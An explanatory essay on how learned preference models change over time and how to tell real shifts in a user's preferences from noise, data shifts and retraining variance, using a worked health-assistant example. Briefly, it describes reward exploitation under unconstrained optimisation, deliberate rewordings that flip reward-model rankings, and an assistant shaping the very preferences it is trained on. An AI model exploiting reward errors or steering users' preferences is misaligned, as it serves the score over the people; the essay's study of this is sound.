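# Preference change and learned preference models: explaining it, judging it and keeping track of it

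## What changes when a preference model is updated

Preference change is a change in how a person ranks their options, as when someone who used to order the fish now orders the stew. Philosophers and economists study why such changes happen and how a sensible person should plan around them. Preference change also became a subject for engineers when companies began to train AI systems on human judgements. These companies fit a preference model (also called a reward model), which is a program that predicts which of two options people will prefer, usually by giving each option a score. They refit the model as new judgements come in, and sometimes the new version ranks things differently from the old one. Sometimes people's preferences have changed, but the model contains only an estimate of those preferences, and the estimate can also change for reasons unrelated to the people.

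### Preferences and utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks X above Y. The ranking belongs to that person, so it differs from the claim that X really is better. Because a preference always compares options, someone can like two flats and still prefer the one near the park. On the usual reading, this preference is a state of mind that guides choice, and the person rents that flat because of it.

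In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson rejected the mental reading and proposed to define preferences by choices alone. Economists have largely not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though philosophers still argue about whether the economists' concept is the everyday mental one or a separate theoretical one. The disagreement matters for preference models because choices are usually all the data that engineers have. If preferences are just patterns of choice, a model can go wrong only by predicting choices badly, but if they are states of mind, it can predict choices well and still be wrong about preferences. A tired user, for example, might tap the left-hand answer five times in a row without preferring it. The mental reading also allows a preference to explain a choice rather than just redescribe it.

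A utility function represents a person's ranking of options with numbers, so that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. Such a function exists only if the person can compare every pair of options and prefers A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C. Real people sometimes violate each of these conditions. If the numbers express only a ranking, 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 100, 7 and 0. The sizes of the gaps become meaningful only with more information, typically the person's preferences between gambles. On the resulting scale, as on the Celsius scale, differences can be compared but the zero is arbitrary. Economists once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure that gave rise to preferences. In the modern construction, utility is a numerical summary of preferences.

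A derived preference follows from a more basic preference together with beliefs, so it can change when only the beliefs change. For example, a commuter might prefer the train to the bus only because they want to be on time. They believe the train is punctual nine days in ten and the bus six days in ten. If punctual arrival has a utility of 1 and late arrival 0, the expected utilities (each outcome's utility weighted by its probability) are 0.9 for the train and 0.6 for the bus. Then the railway announces engineering works, and the commuter lowers their estimate for the train to 0.3. They now prefer the bus, although their basic preference for being on time hasn't changed.

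A preference is fundamental if it does not rest on a further preference plus beliefs about how to satisfy it. Suppose someone prefers the taste of coffee to the taste of tea and can give no further reason. If they prefer tea ten years later, without having learned anything new about either drink, a fundamental preference has changed. Whether a preference is fundamental depends on the person, not on its object. Some people run in order to be healthy, while others value running itself and want to be healthy so that they can do it. Choice data alone do not show whether a fundamental preference has changed. A log of journeys would record the same switch from train to bus if the commuter had simply stopped liking trains.

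### Fitting a preference model to choices

The standard recipe, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, begins with pairs. People see two answers to the same question and pick one. The engineer then assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, in which every option i has a hidden strength pᵢ greater than zero and

P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

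Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into

P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction the same. The gap can be recovered from the probability P because it equals the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)).

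In an invented example, a company runs a health assistant and keeps a preference model for each user. In January, one user's model gives a 70% probability that the user will prefer a candid answer about their health to a soothing one. The score gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of candour. The company retrains the model in June, and the probability falls to 40%, a gap of about −0.41. Between the two dates, the user keeps talking to the assistant, which the company trained against the January scores.

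Fitting the scores means choosing them to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the engineer computes a loss, −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and adjusts the model to lower the average loss. In January, a candid choice by the user gives a loss of −ln 0.7, about 0.36, and a soothing choice gives −ln 0.3, about 1.20. The magnitude of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap is the probability the model gave to the option the user rejected. So a soothing choice pushes the gap down with a strength of 0.7, while a candid choice pushes it up with a strength of 0.3. Surprising choices therefore change the model most, which is useful if the user has really changed but unhelpful if they tapped the wrong button.

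The gap measures how predictably the user picks one answer over the other, which need not match how much the user cares. Someone with a slight but perfectly consistent preference for short answers would produce a huge gap. A user who is torn over whether to hear bad news might produce a gap near zero, even if that question matters more to them than any other.

Many preference models have a single score for everybody. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of two users, one who prefers a formal answer to a casual one and one who prefers the reverse. A single score fitted to both users comes out about equal for the two answers and satisfies neither user. Personal models avoid this problem, but they rarely rely on one person's choices alone. In the method that *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting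 Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on, all users share a set of scoring directions, which can be loosely pictured as qualities such as warmth or brevity, and each user has their own weights on those directions. The difference between a user's scores for two answers is the weighted sum of the answers' differences along the shared directions. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which concerns image generation, also splits each user's weights into a part common to the population and a personal deviation. A penalty keeps the deviation small unless the user's own choices support it, so predictions for a user who has made few choices are based largely on the preferences of the population.

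### Training a system against the scores

A company fits a preference model in order to use it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for the procedure, the assistant produces answers, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Pushed without limit, this tends to produce answers that exploit errors in the scores, since the preference model is only a stand-in for the people. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the assistant's starting behaviour. In Lambert's presentation the objective is

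average score − β × (divergence from the starting system),

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

If training reaches the best solution of this objective, the odds that the assistant gives one answer over another equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). Suppose the health assistant began by giving candid and soothing answers equally often. With β at 0.5, it would give candid answers about 85% of the time under the January gap of 0.85 and about 31% under the June gap. With β at 0.1, it would give them more than 99.9% of the time in January and less than 2% in June. So when β is small, a 30-point fall in a predicted preference, from leaning towards candid answers to leaning towards soothing ones, can turn an assistant that is almost always candid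 into one that almost never is. This makes it much more important whether the fall corresponds to anything in the user.

### Three things "the preferences changed" can mean

In the plainest sense, preference drift is a change over time in the preferences that the model is meant to predict. For example, a user might prefer candid answers in January and soothing ones in June. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning developed around fixed rewards, whereas human preferences "constantly drift" with experience. The change can involve derived preferences, fundamental ones or both, and philosophers and economists have competing theories of what causes it.

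People also say that preferences changed when the data have started to come from different people or questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not produce a neutral "human preference", because the fitted score depends on whom the company sampled, how it modelled their labels and which loss it minimised. If the company hires different evaluators, the score changes, even though each individual's preferences may have stayed the same. A personal model can change in the same way through the part it shares with other users. Suppose that 0.25 of the January gap came from the population part and 0.60 from the user's own deviation. In spring the company launches in a new market where most people favour soothing answers, and the population part falls to −1.01. The user's gap is now −1.01 + 0.60 = −0.41, so the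 model's prediction for this user has fallen from 70% to 40% without any new choices from them.

A change in the questions can also shift the average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks, whose preference depends on whether they want to light a fire or build a shelter. The description "a candid answer about my health" leaves at least as much unspecified. A person may want candour about a cholesterol reading and comfort about a lump. If the winter's comparisons were mostly about cholesterol and the spring's mostly about lumps, the average shifts though neither preference has changed. The answers themselves may differ too. Companies often collect comparisons on the output of their current system, so the candid answers that the user turned down in May may have been blunter than those they picked in December.

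The remaining possibility is that the preference stayed the same and the model's estimate of it changed. The estimate depends on details of training that carry no information about anybody. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten preference models trained under identical conditions and then applied to the same answers. For the answers that people had accepted, the median variance of the score across the ten models ranged from 3.81 on ordinary chat to 5.14 on safety questions, which is a standard deviation of about two points. Some of that spread is harmless, because two models whose scores differ by a constant make the same prediction for every comparison. But the models also differed in the gap they gave between two answers' scores, and in some cases in which answer they predicted people would prefer. They differed much less on reasoning problems.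 Small differences between models are enough to produce this variation. In a similar ensemble in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), all ten models shared one frozen language model and differed only in the small scoring layer on top.

Preference models disagree more when their underlying language models also differ. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared preference models built on separately pretrained language models, using each to pick the best of 16 candidate answers. Two such models chose different answers more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful replies. Companies often replace their underlying models. If the June retraining started from a new one, that alone might have reordered the two health answers, and there would be no reason to trust either month's ranking over the other.

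An update is a change in an estimate, and it can be right or wrong about the person. If the user's real rate of preferring candour fell from 70% in January to 40% in June, as the model estimated, then the model tracked the user, meaning that it kept predicting their preferences as those changed. If the real rate was 55% all along, both estimates were off by 15 points and the user's preference didn't change. If it was 40% all along, the June update corrected a mistake. The user may also have come to prefer soothing answers in spring, while the score fell only because of the new market. The June estimate would then be correct by luck, and the next change in the customer base could make it wrong. A person's preferences can also change while the model's estimate stays the same, and then there is no update to prompt anyone to check.

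### The candidate explanations

For the health assistant, the explanations worth considering are these.

| Explanation | What would have happened | Did the user's preference change? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteady answers | The user chose carelessly or while tired, and a few such choices moved the score | No |
| Other questions or answers | The spring comparisons concerned graver symptoms, or the candid answers had become blunter | Not on the January question |
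| Other people's choices | New users who favour soothing answers moved the shared part of the score | No |
| A revised estimate | Retraining altered the prediction, and either month's figure may be the wrong one | No |
| New information | The user learned that their condition is mild and now expects little benefit from candour | Yes, a derived preference |
| A new want | The user came to care more about calm than about knowing | Yes, a fundamental preference |
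| Influence by the system | Months of candid answers from the assistant frightened the user | Yes, derived or fundamental |

The explanations can hold together. Influence concerns the cause of a change, so it is compatible with new information and with a new want, and several explanations may each account for part of the 30 points. The company still has to take the questions in some order, and a sensible one is:

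1. Did the user's preference change at all, or did the answers, the data or the estimate move?
2. If it changed, did the user learn something or come to want something else?
3. Would the change have happened without the assistant?
4. Was it a legitimate change, one that came about in a way that gives no ground for objection, and does the user endorse it?
5. Which preference should the assistant now serve, January's, June's or some other?
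6. How should the company update the model, and how can it test that the model still tracks the user?

The order matters because the right response to the fall from 70% to 40% depends on its cause. If a few careless taps caused it, the company should leave the January model roughly as it was. If the user learned that their condition is mild, the June model is the better guide, at least until the condition worsens. If the assistant's own answers frightened the user out of wanting to know, adopting the June scores would train the assistant to fit a preference it had produced itself.

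## Checking that preferences changed and the answers are not just noisy

The health assistant's company knows that its model's estimate of the chance that one user prefers candour fell from 70% to 40%. To find out whether the user's preference also changed, the company can ask the same questions again, keep the people and the questions fixed, retrain the January model on its original data, and reword the answers.

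### Asking the same question twice

A prediction that a user will choose candour 70% of the time can fit two very different users. One has settled preferences, always makes the same choice when shown a given pair of answers, and chooses candour in 70% of pairs. The other has no settled view and has a 70% chance of choosing candour each time. If the company shows each of them the same pairs twice, the first user never changes a choice, while the second changes 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of them on average, without any change of preference.

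Most people are probably somewhere in between. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of AI answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent where they had first called an answer only "slightly better", and the researchers left those comparisons out of their later tests. The sample is tiny, but if about a third of choices can change in three days, a company that compares a user's choices in January and June should expect many to differ even if little has happened to the user. The experiment doesn't separate real changes from slips, which are choices that depart from the person's preference, such as when they misread a question. To tell them apart, the participants would also have had to judge the same pair twice on the same day.

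Suppose the company does both. It takes 100 pairs that the user judged in January and shows them twice in one June session, in shuffled order. Between the two June showings, 18% of the answers differ. Between January and June, 34% differ. Assume that the user's preferences stay put during a session and that slips are independent and equally common throughout. Two answers to a question about which the user's preference is fixed differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so a slip rate of 10% produces the 18%: 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the preference has reversed since January, the answers differ unless exactly one is a slip, which means they differ 82% of the time. Writing c for the share of preferences that reversed,

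0.34 = c × 0.82 + (1 − c) × 0.18

c = (0.34 − 0.18) / (1 − 2 × 0.18) = 0.25.

About a quarter of the preferences changed, although 34% of the answers did. Subtracting 18 from 34 gives 16%, which is too low because slips also hide some real reversals.

The reversals may not explain all of the model's 30-point fall. Even if every reversal went from candour to soothing, each reversed pair would move from a 90% to a 10% chance of a candid choice, and the overall share of candid choices would fall by 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 points. If the 100 pairs are typical, at least 10 of the model's 30 points came from something other than the user's preferences. But with only 100 pairs, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 9% to 41% for the share that reversed, and the upper end would account for the whole fall.

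The assumptions can fail too. If the user remembers an answer from half an hour earlier and repeats it, the within-session rate comes out too low. If the rate would have been 26% without memory, the share of changed preferences would be 17% rather than the estimated 25%. If preferences changed mostly on the questions where the user slips most, the 25% estimate is too low. Moods are harder to deal with. A user in pain on the day of the June session might want comfort in every answer and want candour again a week later. The mood affects both June showings, so the calculation counts it as a change of preference. A few more sessions would help, because passing moods make any two sessions differ by about the same amount, while a gradual change makes distant sessions differ more than neighbouring ones.

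### The kidney-allocation study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated questions on a much larger scale. They showed people pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, life years to be gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, about 45 hours apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled to keep people from recognising them. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only them.

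The researchers measured how steady people were in two ways. Response stability applies to a repeated comparison:

response stability = (times the participant chose their more frequent answer) / (times they saw the comparison).

Someone who saw a comparison ten times and chose patient A eight times scores 0.8, and the lowest possible score is 0.5. On average, participants departed from their usual answer in about 6% to 20% of cases, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were more evenly balanced. These percentages can't go straight into the calculation above, because they understate how often two answers differ. The participant in the example departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, but two of their answers picked at random differ about 36% of the time. The measure also combines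 repeats from the same session with repeats from different sessions.

Model stability concerns the whole pattern of someone's choices. For each session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the participant's 60 answers, then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons. The score is

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

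Two models score 0.7 if they agree on 85% of comparisons when chance would give 50%. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). A model with eight features can be quite inaccurate when it is learned from sixty answers, so models from two sessions would disagree somewhat even if the person's preferences were fixed. But disagreement from this error should not grow with time, so the weak correlation is better evidence of real change than the disagreement itself.

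People changed their answers more often when the comparison was a close call for them, when they weighed more features, and when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues infer from this that the instability is not just random noise, but it's not clear that this follows.

A participant with fixed scores for both patients would also change their answer most often on close calls, because a small error is enough to reverse the answer.

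To look for causes, the researchers split the participants at the median of each measure. They measured how complex a person's decision rule was by how evenly the rule weighted the eight features.

| Group | People | What happened to their decision rules | Suggested mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | Began simple and became simpler | Growing reliance on the feature that mattered most to them |
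| Stable answers, unstable models | 49 | Began more complex and became simpler | The same narrowing |
| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | Stayed complex, with little change | Little change of preference, but wavering on single cases |
| Unstable answers, unstable models | 153 | Stayed the most complex, with large shifts in the weights | Judging each case afresh, or answering partly at random |

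None of the mechanisms is certain. Participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been getting tired, in which case their early answers are the better guide, but they may equally have been working out what they cared about, in which case it makes sense to give recent answers more weight. The large shifts in the last group could be real changes or noise, because random answers also move the fitted weights. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show why a person changed, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well. But the reasons people give don't always match their choices. When participants scored the importance of each feature, the match was worst in the groups with stable answers, probably because those people named more features than they used.

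The instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate neural network for each participant, the error rate was on average 0.16 higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. With a GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, the gap was only 0.05, but that model made more errors for every group. Such a gap could appear even if no preferences changed, because nobody can predict random slips.

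Growth in prediction error over time is more informative, because steady noise would make a person as hard to predict next week as tomorrow. Keswani and colleagues trained each participant's model on a single session and tested it on later ones. For the group unstable on both measures, the error rose significantly with the number of comparisons since training in three of the four cases, and narrowly missed significance in the other. Some preferences may therefore have drifted within days. But growing carelessness among participants could also have raised the error. Checking whether participants answered repeated comparisons less consistently within late sessions than within early ones would help to distinguish the two explanations.

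The study covered days rather than years, and the participants were lay people deciding hypothetical cases. Two thirds of the attentive participants dropped out before completing three sessions, and those who stayed may have had unusually stable preferences. Someone who uses a health assistant lives for months with the consequences of what it tells them, so their preferences could plausibly change more than these participants' did.

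### Keeping the people and the questions fixed

Hiring different evaluators can change the results considerably. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them disagreed about 29% of the time. All three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, and on the other 42%, replacing one expert could have reversed the majority. A company that wants to measure change should therefore ask the same people to judge the same answers again, rather than new ones from the current assistant.

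A personal model needs a further precaution because part of its score depends on other users' answers. The company can hold that shared part at its January value of 0.25 and refit only the user's own part. If the user's part stays at 0.60, the gap remains 0.85 and the new customers account for the whole fall. If it drops to −0.66, the gap becomes −0.41 and the fall comes from the user's own answers.

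The company can also correct for a change in the mix of questions. Suppose that in both January and June the user prefers candour in 80% of comparisons about cholesterol and 20% of those about lumps. If cholesterol makes up five sixths of the comparisons in January and one third in June, the average falls from 70% to 40%. Reweighting the June answers to the January mix brings the average back to 70%.

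### Retraining on the old data

Training runs on the same data differ partly because of the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices, which typically include the order of the examples and some of the model's starting values. The company can retrain the January model on the January data with several new seeds and measure how much the candour gap varies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this to measuring one object twice to learn how precise a ruler is before claiming that two objects differ in length. In that project, the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote.

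For the health assistant, the gap fell by 1.26, from 0.85 to −0.41. Suppose that the January gap has a standard deviation of 0.9 across retraining runs with new seeds. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.27 (0.9 × √2), so the fall gives the company no reason to think anything happened. If the standard deviation is 0.2 instead, the difference has a standard deviation of only 0.28, and chance in training is a poor explanation for the fall.

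A preference model's average accuracy can hide how much its results vary between training runs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports five runs with different seeds, in which overall accuracy on a standard test varied by only about 0.011, but accuracy on the part that requires finer distinctions between answers varied by 0.072. It also reports five runs with one fixed seed, to measure the variation that remains. A company should therefore check the spread for the comparison it cares about and, if the spread is large, average several runs for each month. If it switched to a new underlying language model in June, it should also train that model on the January data.

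Seeds affect the assistant as well as the preference model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes repeated training runs on identical examples and notes that different seeds can make a model give different answers. If the company retrained its assistant in spring, the candid answers might have changed in tone only because the seed was different. This is another reason to store the January answers.

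Agreement between seeds doesn't make a prediction right. Ten runs on the same unrepresentative data can all make the same mistake.

### Rewording the answers

If two versions of an answer mean the same thing, the user should normally rank both the same way against a third answer. If a preference model ranks one version above the third answer and the other below it, its score depends on the wording, and a small change in the assistant's style could look like a change in the user's preferences.

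*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the inputs to leading preference models in 28 ways that should not have changed the rankings. Swapping the final-answer formats of two maths solutions could cut accuracy from above 95% to 73%. On a set of difficult chat questions, training a model to give paraphrases similar scores reduced the average accuracy lost to such alterations from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points. However, accuracy on the original wording also fell, from 70.6% to 66.4%.

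*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines the problem formally. Let R(q, a) be the score of answer a to question q, and let a′ and b′ be reworded versions of answers a and b. The model is unstable if people prefer a to b and a′ to b′, but

R(q, a) > R(q, b) and R(q, a′) < R(q, b′).

To find such cases, the researchers identified the words in each answer that most affected the score and had GPT-4o rewrite them. They repeated this until the ranking flipped, up to 15 times. On comparisons about harmlessness, they flipped between 38% and 53% of the rankings that three ordinary preference models had initially got right.

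Those figures measure how often someone can flip a ranking on purpose, so accidental rewordings would flip far fewer. The rewordings also sometimes change something that matters. In one example, the reworded version of a measured reply to someone who drinks to feel better begins with "Wow". This changes the tone while keeping the advice the same, and tone matters to a user choosing between candid and soothing answers.

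Rewording a question can also change how a preference model ranks the answers. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote each question in three equivalent ways and had preference models rank the same four answers each time. The most accurate model built specifically for scoring gave the same complete ranking under all three wordings in about 58% of cases. This standard is strict, since swapping two nearly equal answers counts as a failure. But a much larger general-purpose language model, asked to write out the whole ranking at once, met it in only 16% of cases. The two models were almost equally accurate on single pairs (about 70%), so good accuracy does not guarantee consistent rankings.

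The rewordings themselves need to be checked for changes in meaning. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests models that score recordings of robots. The researchers discarded a rewording if any one of three language models detected a difference in meaning. In a sample of 210 rewordings, this filter caught 24 of the 25 that people had flagged, along with 17 that people had accepted. After filtering, the models still differed widely in how sensitive they were to rewording. A single rewording that replaced an action with its end state, or the reverse, changed one general-purpose model's verdict between success and failure in 26% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a smaller model trained specifically to score robots.

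People are not perfectly steady under rewording either. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* gives a useful baseline here: 

in its user study, ten annotators rated examples under reworded instructions, and their agreement came to 0.80 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also cites an earlier experiment in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. The company should therefore show the reworded pairs to the user as well. If only the model flips, the fault lies in the model. If the user flips too, it becomes less clear what the model was supposed to predict.

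### Preferences that people construct when asked

In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. Each student saw just one version, so nobody reversed an answer. But if the groups were otherwise alike, at least half the students would have answered differently under the other wording. Some critics argue that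 people may hear "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two versions don't quite mean the same thing.

Results like this led many psychologists to think that people often have no ready-made ranking to report and instead construct a preference when asked, drawing on whatever the question brings to mind. This complicates the distinction between change and noise. The calculation with 18% and 34% assumed that a preference lay behind every answer and that slips were departures from it. If the user makes up their mind afresh each time, there is no preference for a slip to depart from, and the 10% slip rate describes only how much their answers vary. The company can still detect a shift in how the user answers the same questions, asked in the same way, but it has less reason to say that a preference the user held in January has reversed.

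The view probably applies to some questions more than others. Participants in the kidney study answered fairly consistently when nearly every feature favoured one patient, and wavered when the features conflicted. Similarly, someone who has lived with an illness for years may know exactly how they want to hear bad news, while someone newly diagnosed may have no idea.

Choosing can also shape later preferences, which psychologists call choice-induced preference change. In 1956 Jack Brehm had people rate household products, choose between two of them, and then rate them again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one. Noise can produce part of this pattern. If the first ratings were imprecise, the choice reveals which product the person already liked more, and the second ratings are likely to move in that direction even if choosing had no effect. Researchers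 can test for this by having a comparison group give both sets of ratings before choosing. Keswani and colleagues' participants may likewise have simplified their rules because they had made so many choices. A company that keeps asking its user about candour could also be shaping the preference it is trying to measure, so it should repeat only as many questions as it needs.

The user may also have had no preference in January about how to be told about a lump, because the question had never come up. Their spring answers would then reflect a new preference, and the company would have no earlier one to compare it with.

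## Explaining a change by new information or by new wants

Suppose the repeated questions show that the health assistant's user really does prefer candour less than they did in January. They may have learned something, or they may have come to want something else. To keep these explanations apart, write the gap between the candid and the soothing answer as

score gap = p × v − c.

Here p is the user's estimate of the chance that a candid answer will help them, v is how much that help is worth to them, and c is the distress a candid answer causes whether or not it helps. A soothing answer neither helps nor distresses, so it counts as zero. In January, p is 0.5, v is 4 and c is 1.15, which gives the gap of 0.85.

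Either a change in what the user believes or a change in what they want could have produced the June gap of about −0.40. If they now think that candour helps in only 18.75% of cases but still value the help at 4, the gap is 0.1875 × 4 − 1.15 = −0.40. If they still think that candour helps half the time but now value the help at 1.5, the gap is 0.5 × 1.5 − 1.15, which is also −0.40.

The explanations lead to different predictions once something new happens. Suppose the symptoms worsen in July and the user comes to think that candour has a 60% chance of helping. If v is still 4, the gap rises to 1.25 and they choose candour 78% of the time. If v is 1.5, the gap is −0.25 and they choose it 44% of the time. A preference model that contained only the June score would predict 40% in both cases.

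### The case for fixed tastes

Some economists would accept only explanations in which the user's basic wants stay the same. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". When behaviour changes, they want economists to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, defined broadly enough to include time, skill and knowledge. They admit that nobody could prove the proposal directly, but argue that it explains more than appealing to changes in taste, because economists who attribute a change to taste usually stop looking for an explanation.

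One of their examples is music. The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that the taste stays the same. In their model, people want musical appreciation, which they produce from listening time and skill. Listening builds skill, so each later hour yields more appreciation. In invented numbers, an hour might give a beginner one unit of appreciation and give the same person two units a few years later. If their time is worth £20 an hour, the price of a unit has fallen from £20 to £10, and they consume more of it, as people do with most things that get cheaper. Their listening time can rise or fall. If they go from four units a week to ten, it rises from four hours to five, but if they stop at six units, it falls to three.

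Heroin is the opposite case in the model. The user wants euphoria, but past use reduces how much of it each dose yields. Suppose a unit of euphoria once took one dose and now takes two. A user who cuts back only from four units to three goes from four doses to six, so their heroin use grows while their euphoria shrinks. This happens only if their demand for euphoria responds weakly to its price. Stigler and Becker therefore predict that a tax on heroin would reduce addicts' use relatively little, whereas a similar cost would reduce a beneficial habit like listening to music much more.

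They explain advertising the same way. On their account, an advertisement for jewellery makes people believe, rightly or wrongly, that the jewellery will bring them more prestige, rather than making them want prestige more.

Explanations of this kind are very easy to construct. Suppose the health assistant's user has always wanted peace of mind. Candid answers were a good way to get it in January, when the user had a lot to learn. By June they had learned most of what they needed, and reassurance worked better. If they had moved towards candour instead, one could say that practice had taught them to make better use of candid answers, as with the music. An account that would have fitted either result doesn't explain why the user moved one way rather than the other. Gene Callahan, in a 2001 essay for the Mises Institute, which promotes a rival school of economics, complained that Stigler and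 Becker had defined changes of taste out of existence.

This complaint is fair against the general thesis but less so against the particular models. Evidence that addicts' heroin use responds strongly to price would seriously weaken the heroin model. But an economist could then keep the thesis by replacing euphoria with some other hidden commodity, so evidence against one model barely weakens the thesis.

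There are also positive reasons to think that fundamental preferences change. If preferences are states of mind, they depend on the brain, which heroin, growing up and pregnancy all alter. Strohmaier and Messerli argue in *Preference Change*, a philosophical survey, that anyone who insists on fixed tastes in such cases has to explain why these alterations leave every basic preference untouched. The fixed-taste account is not always simpler, either. Bradley (2009) points out in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* that the beliefs one must attribute to people to keep their tastes fixed can be as arbitrary as a change of taste. Yet Hargreaves Heap (2024) finds in *What to Do about Preference Change* that economics has largely ignored the subject.

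A preference can be fundamental even if new information could change it. Someone who prefers chocolate to strawberry ice cream would drop that preference if they thought the chocolate was poisoned, but this dependence on beliefs doesn't justify the more radical doubt about whether people have any fundamental preferences to change. To have none, a person would need either an endless chain of further reasons, which no finite brain could store, or a circle in which each preference ultimately justifies itself.

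### Three ways for beliefs and desires to change

Bradley, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, assesses the fixed-taste thesis by comparing three models, each allowing more to change than the one before.

In classical conditioning, a person learns a fact for certain and adjusts their probabilities to it, while their desires and initial beliefs stay fixed. Suppose that in January the user thinks their condition is equally likely to be serious or mild. They think a candid answer would help with probability 0.8125 if it is serious and 0.1875 if it is mild, so p is 0.5 overall. In spring a doctor tells them that it is mild. They rule out the serious case, so p falls to 0.1875 and the gap drops to −0.40, while v stays at 4. The model covers ordinary learning well, but it leaves out experiences that change someone's mind without establishing any fact.

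Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, covers those. A blurry scan might raise the user's probability of a mild condition from 0.5 to 0.9 without settling the matter. The new probability of any proposition X is then

new P(X) = Σ P(X given Aᵢ) × new P(Aᵢ),

where the Aᵢ are the possibilities that the experience bears on, here "mild" and "serious", and Σ means adding up over all of them. So p becomes 0.9 × 0.1875 + 0.1 × 0.8125 = 0.25. The gap falls to −0.15, and the user chooses candour 46% of the time. Because no certain fact dictates the 0.9, this model lets people revise their prior beliefs as well as take in new information.

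The formula still keeps conditional beliefs fixed, such as how likely candour is to help if the condition is serious. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) extends the method to changes in those beliefs. For example, a user who stopped trusting the assistant's advice on serious illness might lower the 0.8125 to 0.1875. Then p would fall to 0.1875 even though they thought their condition no milder than before. In all these cases, the user's fundamental desires stay the same.

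Generalised conditioning lets desires change as well. If beliefs happen to stay fixed, the rule simplifies, as Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, shows, to

new V(X) = V(X) + Σ [new V(Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ)] × P(Aᵢ given X),

where V(X) is the desirability of X, roughly how much the person would welcome its being true. When an outcome becomes less desirable, everything that might bring it about becomes less desirable too, in proportion to its chance of doing so. Let the possibilities be that an answer helps the user and that it does not. The desirability of help falls by 2.5, from 4 to 1.5. A candid answer brings help half the time, so its desirability falls by 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, from 0.85 to −0.40. A soothing answer never brings help, so it stays at zero.

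The rule assumes that the user's preferences among different ways of getting help have not changed. If the user now cared less about help with lumps but as much as before about help with cholesterol, the possibilities would have to distinguish the two kinds of help.

This extra coverage makes the model harder to test. According to Grüne-Yanoff, Bradley showed that generalised conditioning can connect any two combinations of beliefs and desires, given a suitable choice of possibilities. It can therefore represent every change of preference, so it is open to the objection Callahan raised against Stigler and Becker. The calculation above shows how the user's attitudes would fit together if the user had come to value help less. It isn't evidence that this happened, and it doesn't identify what would have caused the change.

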